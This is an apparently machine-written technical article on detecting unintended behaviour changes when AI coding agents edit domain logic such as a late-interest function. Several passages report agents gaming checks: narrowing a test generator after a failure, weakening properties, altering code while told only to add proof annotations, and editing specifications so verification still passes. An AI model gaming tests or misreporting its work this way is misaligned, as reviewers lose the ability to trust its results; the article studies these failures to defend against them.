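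An agent can also narrow a generator after finding a failure. Naziri and colleagues describe an agent that reported a bug in a PyTorch function, then left a final test that no longer generates the kind of call that failed. They recommend keeping the agent's reports and recording which inputs its tests exclude. After an edit, an agent might well treat failures at month ends as false alarms and exclude the 31st. The properties for protected behaviour should therefore be in a file that the agent cannot change.

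### Tests written from the edited code

Teams often ask an agent to write tests for its own patch, but such tests can require faulty behavior. In an experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests did so. In one pull request to SciPy, a scientific computing library, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error.

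Those were unit tests with fixed inputs, written by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, so the percentages don't carry over to properties. A property like "each further day raises the interest" contains no amount for a model to copy from faulty output. But a model that reads the 30/360 code might still weaken the property to "each further day never lowers the interest".

The information a model receives clearly affects the tests it writes. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write unit tests for 318 Java methods with real, documented bugs. They ran each test on both the buggy method and the developers' corrected version. They also had each model describe what the method should do, then write tests from that description instead of the code.

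| What the model worked from | Tests that enforced the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The buggy code and a description | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| A description alone | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| A description written after a search for mistakes | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| The corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

Adding a description barely helped while the buggy code was still in the prompt. Removing the code did help, even though the model had written the description from that code. The models that wrote the most tests that exposed bugs when given correct code also tended to write the most tests that enforced bugs when given buggy code. A more capable model may therefore not solve the problem, although all 11 models tested are now old.

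The researchers read the descriptions from two of the models. Between 15% and 21% still contained the bug, and 47% to 62% stated the correct behaviour. That recovery rate would probably be lower for domain rules. A model can guess that a method should have escaped special characters in a web page, but 30/360 doesn't look like a mistake. A description written from the edited interest function would most likely present 30/360 as the rule.

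*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* measures the tendency of generated tests to vary with the size of an edit more than with its meaning. The researchers made small changes to short programs from a public collection and asked eight models to write new tests without seeing the original. After harmless edits, such as adding an empty `else` branch, only 18% of the new tests ran the same lines as those for the original program, compared with 29% after edits that changed the program's behaviour. The harmless edits were larger, averaging 2.4 lines, while the behaviour-changing edits averaged one.

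When the edits changed behaviour, 23,977 of the 119,163 new tests failed on the edited program, and 99% of those passed on the original. The researchers think the models remembered similar programs from their training data and tested for the usual behaviour. Such failures would help catch drift, since each one points to a real change. But this depends on the models having seen similar programs, and a company's billing rules are unlikely to be in the training data. Even with these familiar exercises, about four in five tests passed on the edited program and so didn't detect the change.

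### Properties from documents and from the old version

Properties are safer when they come from a source the edit could not have changed, such as documentation. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 78% of the tests used properties stated in documentation, and 14% used properties taken from code. Domain logic often lacks documentation of this quality, but a rule sheet can take its place. For example, the row "free up to and including day 5" provides the bound in the table of properties, and a generator that draws delays from 0 to 5 days tries day 5 about once in six inputs.

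The old code is the other source of properties. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (Bauer, Glock and Pinzger, 2026) presents a tool that derives properties from Java methods by symbolic execution, which runs a method on symbols instead of actual values. For each path through the method, the tool records the condition for taking that path, a formula for the result and any changes to stored data. It turns the condition into an input generator and the formula into a property.

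The paper's example is a method for withdrawing money from a bank account, which treats amounts above the balance as a special case. Two unit tests, one with an amount well above the balance and one with an amount well below it, run every branch but miss a change from `>` to `>=`. The tool treats an amount equal to the balance as a separate path, so it generates a separate property for that boundary.

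On a collection of small arithmetic programs, test suites that included these properties caught 63.8% of planted faults, compared with 55.2% for EvoSuite, an established generator of unit tests. In 11 real projects, the tool produced usable properties for only 2.8% of the methods, and its suites did slightly worse than EvoSuite's (48.6% against 50.9%). The main obstacle is that the tool accepts only methods whose inputs are simple values such as numbers and text, so it would not accept a Java version of the interest function that takes date objects. The generated tests also allow decimal results to differ by 0.01, which is one cent in a dollar amount.

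If the old version still runs, comparing the two versions directly is simpler than deriving properties from the old one. Derived properties are more useful once the old version no longer runs, because unlike saved results they can check new inputs, but they also preserve the old version's bugs.

### Checking the properties with mutants

A test that checks too little can pass even when the code is wrong. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, warn that generated tests may omit meaningful checks or contain assertions that are always true. Code coverage doesn't reveal these flaws, because a test can run a line without checking its result. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, therefore evaluates them by the mutants (planted faults) they catch.

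Many mutants are irrelevant to a given property, so *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) counts a mutant as caught only if a test makes it violate the property, and leaves mutants that cannot violate it out of the score. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) has a model list the properties stated in a function's documentation and then, for each property, write mutants, which are faulty versions of the function that violate it. A property counts as covered if the test catches at least one of its mutants.

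For domain logic, the known kinds of drift make good mutants. A tester could plant each one, such as 30/360, `<` in place of `<=`, or rounding half up, in a copy of the old interest function. The inputs are random, so results can vary between runs. With 100 inputs, the monotonicity test misses 30/360 in about one run in seven, so each mutant needs several runs or more inputs.

Another mutant counts actual days but divides by 360 instead of 365. It raises every charge by 1.4% and still satisfies every property in the table. The function's original unit test catches it, because a full year's interest on $10,000.00 comes to $740.14 instead of $730.00. A mutant that rounds half up also satisfies all seven properties, but the worked case of $100.50 paid 50 days late catches it. The worked cases from the rule sheet should therefore stay in the test suite alongside the properties.

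## Checking code against a written specification

A mutant that counts actual days but divides by 360 passes all seven properties for the interest function, because each property limits the charge without fixing it. A specification can fix it exactly. A specification check compares code with a written statement of what it must do, using types, static analysis, run-time contracts or proof. These methods differ in how much work they take and in what a clean result guarantees:

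| Check | What it covers | Work it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Types for units | Every run, but only mix-ups between declared types | Declaring the types and converting between them |
| Static unit analysis | Every run, for the units a tool can infer | A few annotations, or files that already state the units |
| Run-time contracts | The runs that actually happen | Writing the conditions, and some computing time |
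| Proof | Every valid input, for whatever the specification states | An exact specification, and code that a verifier can read |

### Types for units and currencies

Take the edit that makes the billing code pass dollars to the interest function, which expects cents. If both amounts are plain integers, nothing in the code looks wrong. Separate types make the mistake visible:

```python
Cents = NewType("Cents", int)
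Dollars = NewType("Dollars", int)

def late_interest(principal: Cents, rate_bp: int, due: date, paid: date) -> Cents: ...

balance = Dollars(10_000)
late_interest(balance, 730, due, paid)  # the type checker rejects this line
```

A type checker such as mypy reports an error on the last line without running the program. Python ignores these types, so they help only if someone runs the checker after each edit. An agent can easily silence the error by writing `Cents(balance)`, which relabels 10,000 dollars as 10,000 cents. It makes sense to allow that call in only one conversion function and to search for it everywhere else. Adding `Cents` to `Dollars` also passes the check, because both count as integers. A small class with its own rule for addition would reject it.

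Types for currencies work in the same way, but none of these types catches the switch to the 30/360 convention, because both day-count helpers take two dates and return an integer. A team could expose the swapped helper by defining an `ActualDays` type and having the interest formula accept nothing else. But someone would have to anticipate that mistake, and the type would still not catch a division by 360. Types also miss the cancellation deadline's move to UTC, since the old and new deadlines are both of type `datetime` in Python.

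### Inferring units in existing code

Declaring a type for every variable in an old program is a lot of work. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the popular open-source drone control programs used a unit library, although unit errors make up over 10% of the bugs in such programs. The tool it presents, also called SA4U, works out units without annotations from developers.

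SA4U takes some units from the files that define messages between a drone and its controller. For other variables, it runs the program in a simulator and compares their values with quantities whose units are known. If a variable called `target_altitude` keeps matching the altitude that the simulated drone eventually reaches, the two probably share a unit. It then collects the constraints that the source code places on these units and reports an error if no assignment of units satisfies them all.

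The tool found 14 previously unknown bugs in two widely used programs, ArduPilot and PX4. It looks for errors like an older ArduPilot bug, in which a function that predicts the distance to an obstacle subtracted metres from centimetres. As a result, the drone could fail to detect that it would pass too close.

Some earlier tools miss this bug because they record only that both values are lengths. SA4U also records the scale, so it treats centimetres and metres as different types. Scale also matters for the freight program that confused short tons with metric tonnes, since both are units of mass. A billing program's database schema or interface documentation may specify units in much the same way as the message files do.

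*Incremental units-of-measure verification* (Danish, Orchard and Rice, 2024) presents a tool that can check the units in a Fortran program when only a few variables are annotated. It reads the units from comments, so the program itself does not change. The tool first suggests which variables to annotate. For a short program that computes the height of a thrown object, it suggests annotating three of the five variables (the acceleration, the starting speed and the height), then infers that the starting height is in metres and the time in seconds. It can check a large program one module at a time. In real scientific models, it found both bugs and undocumented unit conversions.

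Danish and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that explains what unit checks leave open. If a function without side effects works for any unit and returns the unit it receives, it must have the form

*f*(*n*) = *k* · *n*

for some constant *k*. Before rounding, the interest on a given pair of dates has this form. For a debt due on 31 January and paid on 31 March, *k* is 0.0118 under the actual-day rule and about 0.0122 under 30/360. The units are consistent for any *k*. They can't tell 365 from 360 either, because both are days per year.

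### Run-time contracts

A contract states conditions that the program checks while it runs. Besides invariants, it can contain preconditions, which must hold when a function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. Here is a contract for the interest function after the agent has added partial payments, which arrive in date order:

```python
def late_interest(principal, rate_bp, due, payments):
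    assert sum(p.amount for p in payments) == principal        # precondition
    lines, total = compute_interest(principal, rate_bp, due, payments)
    assert sum(lines) == total                                 # invariant
    if (payments[-1].day - due).days <= 5:
        assert total == 0                                      # postcondition
    return lines, total
```

If an edit changes `<=` to `<` in the grace period, the postcondition fails the first time a real customer pays exactly 5 days late. The precondition catches a unit error if the principal arrives in dollars and the payments in cents, but not if both arrive in dollars.

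A contract can also check conditions that are hard to prove. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) checks some preconditions at run time because a verifier may run out of time trying to prove that a list of 100 items is sorted, whereas a running program can check the list directly.

The drawback is that the contract detects the error only when a customer's bill triggers it, so the team has to decide beforehand how to handle a failure. Setting the failed bill aside for a person to check is probably better than stopping a monthly run of 100,000 bills. Python also skips every `assert` when it runs with the `-O` option, so a production system may need ordinary checks that raise an error.

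This contract still accepts 30/360. Adding a line that recomputes the charge from the actual number of days would make the contract reject 30/360, but that line would be a second implementation of the rule. The question is then whether a tool could prove that the two implementations always agree.

### Proving the interest rule

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them for every valid input. For a customer who pays everything at once, the specification could look like this, with each date given as a number of days since some fixed day:

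```dafny
function RoundHalfEven(n: int, d: int): int
  requires d > 0
{
  var q, r := n / d, n % d;
  if 2 * r > d || (2 * r == d && q % 2 == 1) then q + 1 else q
}

method LateInterest(cents: nat, rateBp: nat, due: int, paid: int)
  returns (interest: int)
  requires due <= paid
  ensures paid - due <= 5 ==> interest == 0
  ensures paid - due > 5 ==>
    interest == RoundHalfEven(cents * rateBp * (paid - due), 3_650_000)
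```

The divisor, 3,650,000, is 365 days times the 10,000 basis points in 100%. For the payment on 31 March, the formula gives 1,000,000 × 730 × 59 / 3,650,000 = 11,800 cents. Code that uses 30/360 returns 12,167, so no proof exists and the verifier reports that the postcondition might not hold. The verifier would also reject `<` in the grace period, rounding half up, and the mutant that divides actual days by 360.

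A proof can fail even when the code is correct, because the solver sometimes needs intermediate steps, called annotations, to complete it. Language models now write many of these annotations.

### Proving that protected behaviour is unchanged

The old program can serve as the specification, as it does in differential testing. If the old and new calculations are both Dafny functions, a lemma (a statement for the verifier to prove) can say that they agree on every single payment:

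```dafny
lemma SinglePaymentUnchanged(cents: nat, rateBp: nat, due: int, paid: int)
  requires due <= paid
  ensures NewInterest(cents, rateBp, due, [(cents, paid)])
       == OldInterest(cents, rateBp, due, paid)
```

This proof doesn't require anyone to write down the day count or even know about it. Unlike a comparison on random inputs, it covers every possible single payment. But like any differential test, it accepts the old program's bugs as correct, and it doesn't check the charge for partial payments.

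*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe update in nearly the same terms, as one where the new code gives the same output as the old on every input that the request does not affect. Their system, PROOF, describes a codebase in structured English, has a model rebuild the code from the description, and runs the project's existing tests. These tests don't prove mathematically that an update is safe, and by definition they miss silent drift.

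An equivalence proof is practical only for code in a language that a verifier supports, and most billing programs are written in languages such as Python or Java. Dafny can translate its programs into Python, so a team could keep the calculation in a small Dafny file and leave the database, emails and invoices in the existing code. The proof would then cover the calculation but not the code that calls it, so the interest would still be wrong if that code passed dollars to a function that works in cents.

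### Specifications that allow too much

Proof establishes only that the code conforms to the specification. Suppose the interest function had a single postcondition:

```dafny
ensures interest >= 0
```

The correct charge of 11,800 cents satisfies the specification, and so does the 12,167 cents calculated under the 30/360 day count. A function that always returns zero would pass too. An agent could therefore change the day count, rerun the verifier and truthfully report that the code is still verified.

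Silva and colleagues describe earlier research on IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its code ensured that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers removed the protection with a small patch, and the program still passed verification.

Silva and colleagues give a precise test for such gaps. If *Q*(*x*, *y*) is the postcondition for input *x* and output *y*, the outputs that a specification allows for *x* are

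*A*(*x*) = { *y* : *Q*(*x*, *y*) }

The specification is strong if *A*(*x*) contains exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it contains more than one for some input. Their tool, DafnyCert, tries to establish which is the case:

1. It writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input and claims that the results are equal. When Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the method's specification and ignores its code. If it can prove the claim, the specification allows only one output.
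2. If the proof fails, the tool makes mutants of the method and keeps those that still pass verification.
3. It runs the original and the remaining mutants on generated inputs. A difference in output proves that the specification is weak.

One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its only postcondition was that the result is not negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 also passes verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. The method came from a benchmark that had labelled the specification strong.

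The researchers obtained certificates for all 3,910 methods in two benchmarks, 91.3% of them automatically. They found 3,323 of the specifications weak, but this reveals little about ordinary practice because the larger benchmark had a language model write weak specifications on purpose. In the smaller benchmark, people had judged whether each specification captured the task, and the certificates contradicted 20 of their 218 labels. In 19 of those cases, people had labeled a weak specification "strong", so they evidently overlook gaps in specifications even for short programs written as exercises.

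A strong specification can still be wrong. If someone replaced `paid - due` with a 30/360 count and 3,650,000 with 3,600,000, the postcondition would still allow exactly one charge for each input, and DafnyCert could certify it as strong. A reviewer can learn which convention the contract requires only from the rule sheet or the person who confirmed it.

### When models write the specification

If one model writes both the specification and the code, it may make the same mistake in both, and a proof that they match will not reveal it. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) gave the two jobs to different models. One turned the eligibility criteria of a clinical trial, such as age limits, into a Dafny condition. The other wrote a program from the same text without seeing the condition's thresholds, and Dafny checked whether the program satisfied the condition.

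When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs in separate sessions, the results agreed on 59.3% of 91 documents. Results from the newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on only 34.4% of 96 documents and set incompatible limits on the same quantity in 42.7%. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models started from the same list of extracted facts, which hid their disagreements, and 50 of 52 programs passed at the first attempt.

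The experiment probably exaggerates how often two careful readings differ, because one model was told to keep the exact wording and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. Even so, eligibility rules are domain logic, and whether a limit includes its endpoint is the same kind of question as whether day 5 is free. A team could turn such disagreements into questions for the expert.

Maji also found a program that passed by calling the other model's condition instead of working out the answer. This happened once, with the weakest model in the study.

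Models asked to complete a proof sometimes alter the program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) shows a case where a model was supposed to add only annotations to a loop but also changed the starting value from `a+1` to `a`, so the verifier was checking a different program. DafnyPro prevents this by removing the added annotations from the model's answer and comparing the rest with the original. If anything differs, it rejects the answer before running the verifier.

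With this check and two aids for finding proofs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 86% of the proofs in a benchmark of 782 programs, 16 percentage points more than without them. The model is old, so the score is weak evidence of what agents can prove now. The comparison is still useful, but an agent that adds partial payments has to change the code, so for that task the check should allow code changes and require the specification to stay identical.

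### A rounding rule lost in translation

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ForTress*, used proof to catch and repair a rounding error in translated scientific programs. The Fortran function `ANINT` rounds to a whole number and sends exact halves away from zero. Language models often translate it as `np.round` from Python's NumPy library, which sends halves to the even neighbour:

| Input | `ANINT` | `np.round` |
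|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| −2.5 | −3 | −2 |

The rounding convention of `np.round` would be right for the interest function, but it is drift in Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials, where it changed all three components of a calculated dipole from −4 to 4.

Claude Opus 4.6 mistranslated an average of 46.5 out of 50 code snippets that use `ANINT` or a related function, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 still mistranslated an average of 34.5. The newer model sometimes wrote `math.floor(x + 0.5)`, which gives the wrong result for numbers just below 0.5.

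ForTress has a model write each translation as a reusable rule, then state in Lean what the rule must preserve. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One rule replaced `ANINT` with `np.round`, on the claim that the two give the same result for every input. The model disproved this with the input 5/2, which `ANINT` rounds to 3 and `np.round` rounds to 2. It then wrote a replacement that cuts off the fraction and moves one away from zero if the fraction was at least a half. Lean confirmed that this matches `ANINT` for every real number. Ordinary software then applied the repaired rule wherever `ANINT` appeared, so the correction did not depend on a model repeating it.

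Human experts had to check that the Lean definitions describe Fortran and Python correctly. The rounding proof also covers only exact real numbers, but computers store most fractions approximately. Across 15 scientific programs, the team collected 193 rules and examined 188 claims about them. It had proofs for 121 of the claims, including 31 that held only after a counterexample led to a repair. The translated programs matched the originals bit for bit on every test. Running the model cost $960, compared with $1,721 for direct translation.

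For a billing program, the same approach would mean moving the day count and the rounding into small helpers, proving them correct once, and having agents call them. An agent could still call the wrong helper, but that is easier to spot in a patch than a changed formula.

### What proof now costs

Until recently, formal proof would have been too expensive for most teams. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years, but the project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody needs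 to read them all, because a small trusted program checks each step.

The proofs show that each of 239 test programs built from the libraries exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB in a model of one type of computer. They don't show that the domain logic is correct, because an interest function that charges $121.67 instead of $118.00 can also exit normally.

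"Does not crash" is a specification that suits almost any program, so the project could take it from existing tests. Late-payment interest has no such general specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing its assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the results from DafnyCert and Maji's experiment also suggest this.

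### Choosing a level of checking

A reasonable approach is to give each line of the rule sheet the check that takes the least work and still rejects the likely mistakes, and to test that check by planting those mistakes in a copy of the code. For the interest function, types are enough to separate cents from dollars. A contract can enforce the grace period and the sum of the line amounts on every real bill. The day count and the rounding need an exact formula, and a proof is worth the effort if the calculation is small and an error would reach many customers. If the code is too entangled to prove, worked cases and a comparison with the old version are the practical alternative.

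An unconfirmed rule should not become a postcondition, because the proof would then enforce a guess. An equivalence proof is safer in that case, because it shows only that the edit did not change the code's behavior.

None of this helps if the agent can edit the specification or the definitions it relies on, so both must be protected. If an agent deletes `&& q % 2 == 1` from `RoundHalfEven`, the rule becomes "round half up", although the text of the postcondition stays the same. For the same reason, contracts, type definitions and type checker settings belong in separate files that the agent cannot edit.

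DafnyCert's validator is a good model for protecting the specification from an agent's edits. It regenerates the protected text from the original source and rejects any submission that differs by even one byte outside the permitted regions. It also rejects commands such as `assume`, which tells Dafny to accept a claim without proof. After every agent edit, a team could similarly restore the specification from a copy that the agent can't write to, then run the verifier. If a request changes a rule, the person responsible for that rule should edit the specification before the agent starts.

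## Deciding whether a difference was intended

A reviewer can tell from a failed proof, a broken property or a mismatch between two versions that a program now behaves differently, but not whether anyone intended the change. To find that out, the reviewer has to look outside the code, at the request, the ticket behind it and the written rules.

Most differences turn out to be intended. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) labelled 164 behavioural differences from pull requests to popular Python libraries and judged 139 (85%) intended. Even a narrow repair can change more than the fault it targets. The tool in *DeepDiff* (2026) checks whether a security patch also affects harmless inputs, and it flagged some patches written by the projects' own developers. For example, a bug crashed the smart-card software OpenSC only when a certain value was 0, but the developers'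 patch deliberately changed the behaviour for negative values too. The tool can't distinguish such a change from a mistake, so it gives the developer an input that shows the difference and lets them decide.

### A triage procedure

A difference can have four outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence for it | Who decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The request asks for the new result or can't be met without it | The person who made the request | Update the rule sheet and the tests |
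| Harmless | No rule covers the difference, and nothing that reads the output depends on it | Whoever maintains the code that reads the output | Ignore it in later comparisons |
| Accidental bug fix | The old result broke a confirmed rule and the new one follows it | The person with authority over the rule | Accept it openly, or remove it and make it a separate request |
| Drift | There is no evidence for any of the other three | Nobody needs to, because this is the default | Undo the change |

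A reviewer can sort each difference as follows:

1. Describe the difference in one sentence, with the simplest input that shows it and both results.
2. Rule out a faulty comparison. Run it again, and check that the program is supposed to accept this input.
3. Look for permission in the request, the ticket and the rule sheet.
4. If there is none, find out which result the rules require and which other code uses the output.
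5. Check whether the agent's report mentions the difference.
6. Save the decision with the reason and the name of the person who made it, so that nobody has to answer the same question after the next edit.

The agent's report comes late in this procedure because an agent can't give itself permission. Suppose the report on the interest patch includes the line "day counts now follow the 30/360 convention". The change is no longer silent, but nobody requested it, so the reviewer should still undo it or ask the person responsible for the rule. A report can support a claim of permission only if it cites something that existed before the edit, such as a paragraph in a linked document.

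### Three differences in the interest function

Suppose three agents each try to add partial payments to the interest function. In each case, comparing the new version with the old one shows one difference for customers who pay everything at once. The debt is $10,000.00 at 7.30%.

| Payment | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Due on 31 January 2026, paid on 31 March | $118.00 | $121.67 |
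| 30 days late in 2028 | $60.00 | $59.84 |
| 3 days late | No line amounts, total $0.00 | One line amount of $0.00, total $0.00 |

The $121.67 difference is drift because it comes from the 30/360 convention, and the rule sheet protects the old day count. The old day count can already split a period correctly (30 days plus 29 days makes 59).

The change to $59.84 is an accidental bug fix, because it corrects the leap-year error noted on the rule sheet. Some customers may already have paid the higher amount that year, and another program may still calculate the same interest over 365 days, so the person responsible for the rule needs to know about the change before it reaches customers. It therefore belongs in a separate request.

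The third customer owes nothing in either version, so whether the extra line matters depends on the invoice printer and the ledger export, which both read the line amounts. If they skip lines of $0.00, nobody will notice. If the ledger export writes an entry for every line, the difference is drift, because each customer who pays within the grace period gets an unexplained ledger entry.

### Judging intent from a pull request

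Pradel's tool, Testora, automates part of this work for Python libraries:

1. A language model reads the patch and writes up to 40 short usage examples, half of them for normal use and half for unusual cases.
2. Testora runs the examples on both versions. It discards any difference that disappears on a second run, and shortens the examples that remain.
3. The model reads the title, description, commit messages and discussion of the pull request, along with the two outputs. It then answers five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it could be due to chance, whether the example uses only public functions, whether its inputs are valid, and whether the difference matches the developer's intent.

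Testora reports a difference as unintended only if all five answers support that. One SciPy pull request was supposed to make an entropy function work with more types of array, but it also changed the function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The developers had merged it without noticing the difference. Another SciPy pull request changed only the last few digits of a result. Better precision was a stated aim of that pull request, so Testora classified the difference as intended.

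Across hundreds of pull requests to four libraries, Testora found 19 regressions, one of which was a wrongly formatted time zone offset. Thirteen were still present in the latest code. The developers confirmed ten of those and had fixed eight by March 2025. Testora also found 11 accidental bug fixes, which Pradel suggests maintainers would want to know about too, for example to mention them in release notes. On average, checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes and cost $0.003.

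The model was less reliable at judging intent than these results might suggest. Of the 164 labelled differences, 25 were unintended. The model flagged 60% of these, and 58% of its warnings were correct, which works out to about 15 real problems among 26 warnings. When it had to answer only whether the difference was intended, it flagged 91% of the unintended differences, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, which implies about 95 warnings. The extra questions prevent many false alarms but also cause the model to miss more real problems. These figures are for GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

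Testora infers intent from what developers wrote about their own changes, so it needs to be modified before it can assess an agent's patch. An agent usually writes its description after the edit, and a description that mentions 30/360 could lead the model to classify the switch to 30/360 as intended even if the user didn't ask for it. For an agent's patch, the model should judge intent against the user's original request and use the agent's description only as evidence of whether the agent disclosed the change.

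### Listing what should stay the same

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* reports a less favourable test of Testora. The researchers collected 154 pull requests, half of which developers had later identified as the source of a regression. Using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, Testora flagged 18 of the 77 harmful pull requests and 16 of the 77 clean ones.

Using the same model, the researchers' own tool, ORION, flagged 49 of the harmful changes. Before it writes tests, ORION has the model list which behaviour should change and which must stay the same in each important changed function. For example, one pull request to the video downloader yt-dlp was meant to handle broken Vimeo links in Patreon posts. Testora tested only broken links. ORION's list also required that posts with working links download as before, and a test of that requirement failed on the new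 version.

The list mainly helps the model choose what to test. When the model wrote its tests directly from the patch, without the list, the share of harmful pull requests it flagged fell from 64% to 26%. When the researchers withheld the list and the stated intent only from the final judgement, the share was still 61%. These results support marking protected rules on a rule sheet before the edit.

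ORION also flagged 34 of the 77 clean pull requests, so its warnings need a human reviewer. In a trial on 1,459 recent pull requests to four projects, it produced only 28 warnings. Later changes had already removed the behaviour behind nine of them. The researchers judged nine of the other 19 to be bugs, and maintainers have confirmed eight.

### Catching tests at Meta

Meta has tried a related method on a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines. It relies on Harman and colleagues' distinction between hardening tests and catching tests. A hardening test passes on the current code and protects it against later mistakes. A catching test fails on a proposed change, so it may reveal a mistake before the change goes into use.

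For a proposed version *R* and its predecessor *P*, a test *t* is a strong regression catch if

*t* passes on *P*, *t* fails on *R*, and *t* should fail on *R*

If only the first two conditions are known to hold, *t* is a weak catch. For example, a test that expects $118.00 is a weak catch for the patch that introduced 30/360, and it is also a strong catch because $118.00 is still the right charge. If the request had been to adopt 30/360, the same failure would be a false alarm.

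For practical purposes, Harman and colleagues let the author of a change decide whether a failure is right. This makes less sense when the author is an agent, so the person who requested the change should decide, with help from whoever is responsible for the rule.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two workflows for writing catching tests. The "dodgy diff" workflow treats the new version as a mutant of the old one, without trying to work out what the change is for. A language model then writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

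In the intent-aware workflow, a model infers the purpose of the change from the code, the title and the summary. It then lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong. For partial payments, one risk might be that the new code calculates a different charge for a single payment. The system plants each listed mistake in a copy of the old version, then generates tests that pass on the old version and fail on the faulty copies. Any of these tests that also fails on the real change is a weak catch.

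The researchers also counted weak catches from tests written for other purposes:

| How the tests were written | Tests | Weak catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect the code, but happened to fail on the change | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| For the old version, without seeing the change | 6,693 | 109 | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |

The intent-aware workflow produced at least one weak catch for 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 4.0% for the dodgy-diff workflow. But only about 1% of all 22,126 tests were weak catches, and almost all weak catches are false alarms.

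Becker and colleagues filter the test failures with both fixed rules and language models. Some rules detect faulty tests, such as those with a broken stand-in for another service. Others detect suspicious changes, such as one that is supposed only to add behaviour but alters existing behaviour, as the 30/360 patch does. Separately, the language models rate how likely each failure is to reveal an unexpected bug.

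Discarding the catches with the lowest ratings reduced human review by about 70%. In a sample of 600 discarded catches, more than 98% were false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that rejected everything would score nearly as well. They believe from experience that the filter lost no real bugs, but they did not measure this. The rules and the models agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, which the researchers think is because they pick up different signs. Both gave more suspicious ratings to changes that engineers later rejected, at least for tests from the dodgy-diff workflow.

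### What a 19.5% hit rate means

The team chose 41 of the remaining catches to raise with engineers in September and October 2025. It sent each engineer a short message asking whether the change in behaviour was expected. Engineers confirmed a bug in eight cases (19.5%), and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

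Harman and colleagues had earlier suggested that at least 80% of warnings should be right, or four real bugs for every false alarm. Meta's trial had roughly the reverse, with four false alarms for every real bug. The engineers could tolerate this because they dismissed each false alarm within a few minutes. If we assume five minutes each, the 33 false alarms took less than three hours in total, or about 20 minutes per real bug. At half an hour each, they would have taken about two hours per bug. (Neither figure includes the time that the team spent selecting the 41 cases.)

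The wording of the question matters about as much as the accuracy of the tool. Becker and colleagues found that engineers answer much faster when given a description of the changed behaviour instead of a test to debug. An expression that used to be true and is now false is easy to assess, while a different order of items in a large data structure can take at least ten times as long. For the interest function, a good question would be "A customer who owed $10,000.00 from 31 January and paid on 31 March used to be charged $118.00 and is now charged $121.67. Is that expected?"

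The same hit rate may be a bigger problem when an agent wrote the code. Meta's engineers were asked about their own changes while they still remembered them well. Someone who has only skimmed an agent's patch may not know the answer, and could easily assume that the agent had a reason. If "yes, expected" is right four times out of five, a reviewer may also start to give that answer by habit. It seems sensible to send any question about money, dates or eligibility to the person responsible for the rule, even if someone else reviews the code.

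The hit rate also doesn't show how many bugs the method missed, because the team tested only changes that a separate model had rated high-risk. Nobody knows how many bugs the other changes contained.

### Scoring a patch against the conversation

A user's conversation with an agent is often better evidence of intent than a pull request. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that uses these conversations. One model reads the conversation, the agent's plan, the title and summary of the change and any linked documents, and infers what the developer wanted. A second model, which is given none of these, reads the patch and lists its changes in plain English. A third compares the inferred intent with the list and gives the patch a drift score from 0 to 100.

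The score covers both failures to do what the developer asked and changes that nobody asked for. Unrequested changes raise the score only if they are risky or clearly out of scope, so an accidental bug fix might not count.

The researchers compared the scores with human judgements of 118 patches, which they chose to cover the whole range. The model's score was off by 10.31 points on average. The model chose the same one of five categories as the human in 64.4% of cases, and when it chose a different one, it was usually off by one category. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors much more than small ones, was 0.907.

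| Category | Patches | Share that the model recognised | Share of its verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment (0–10) | 24 | 83% | 95% |
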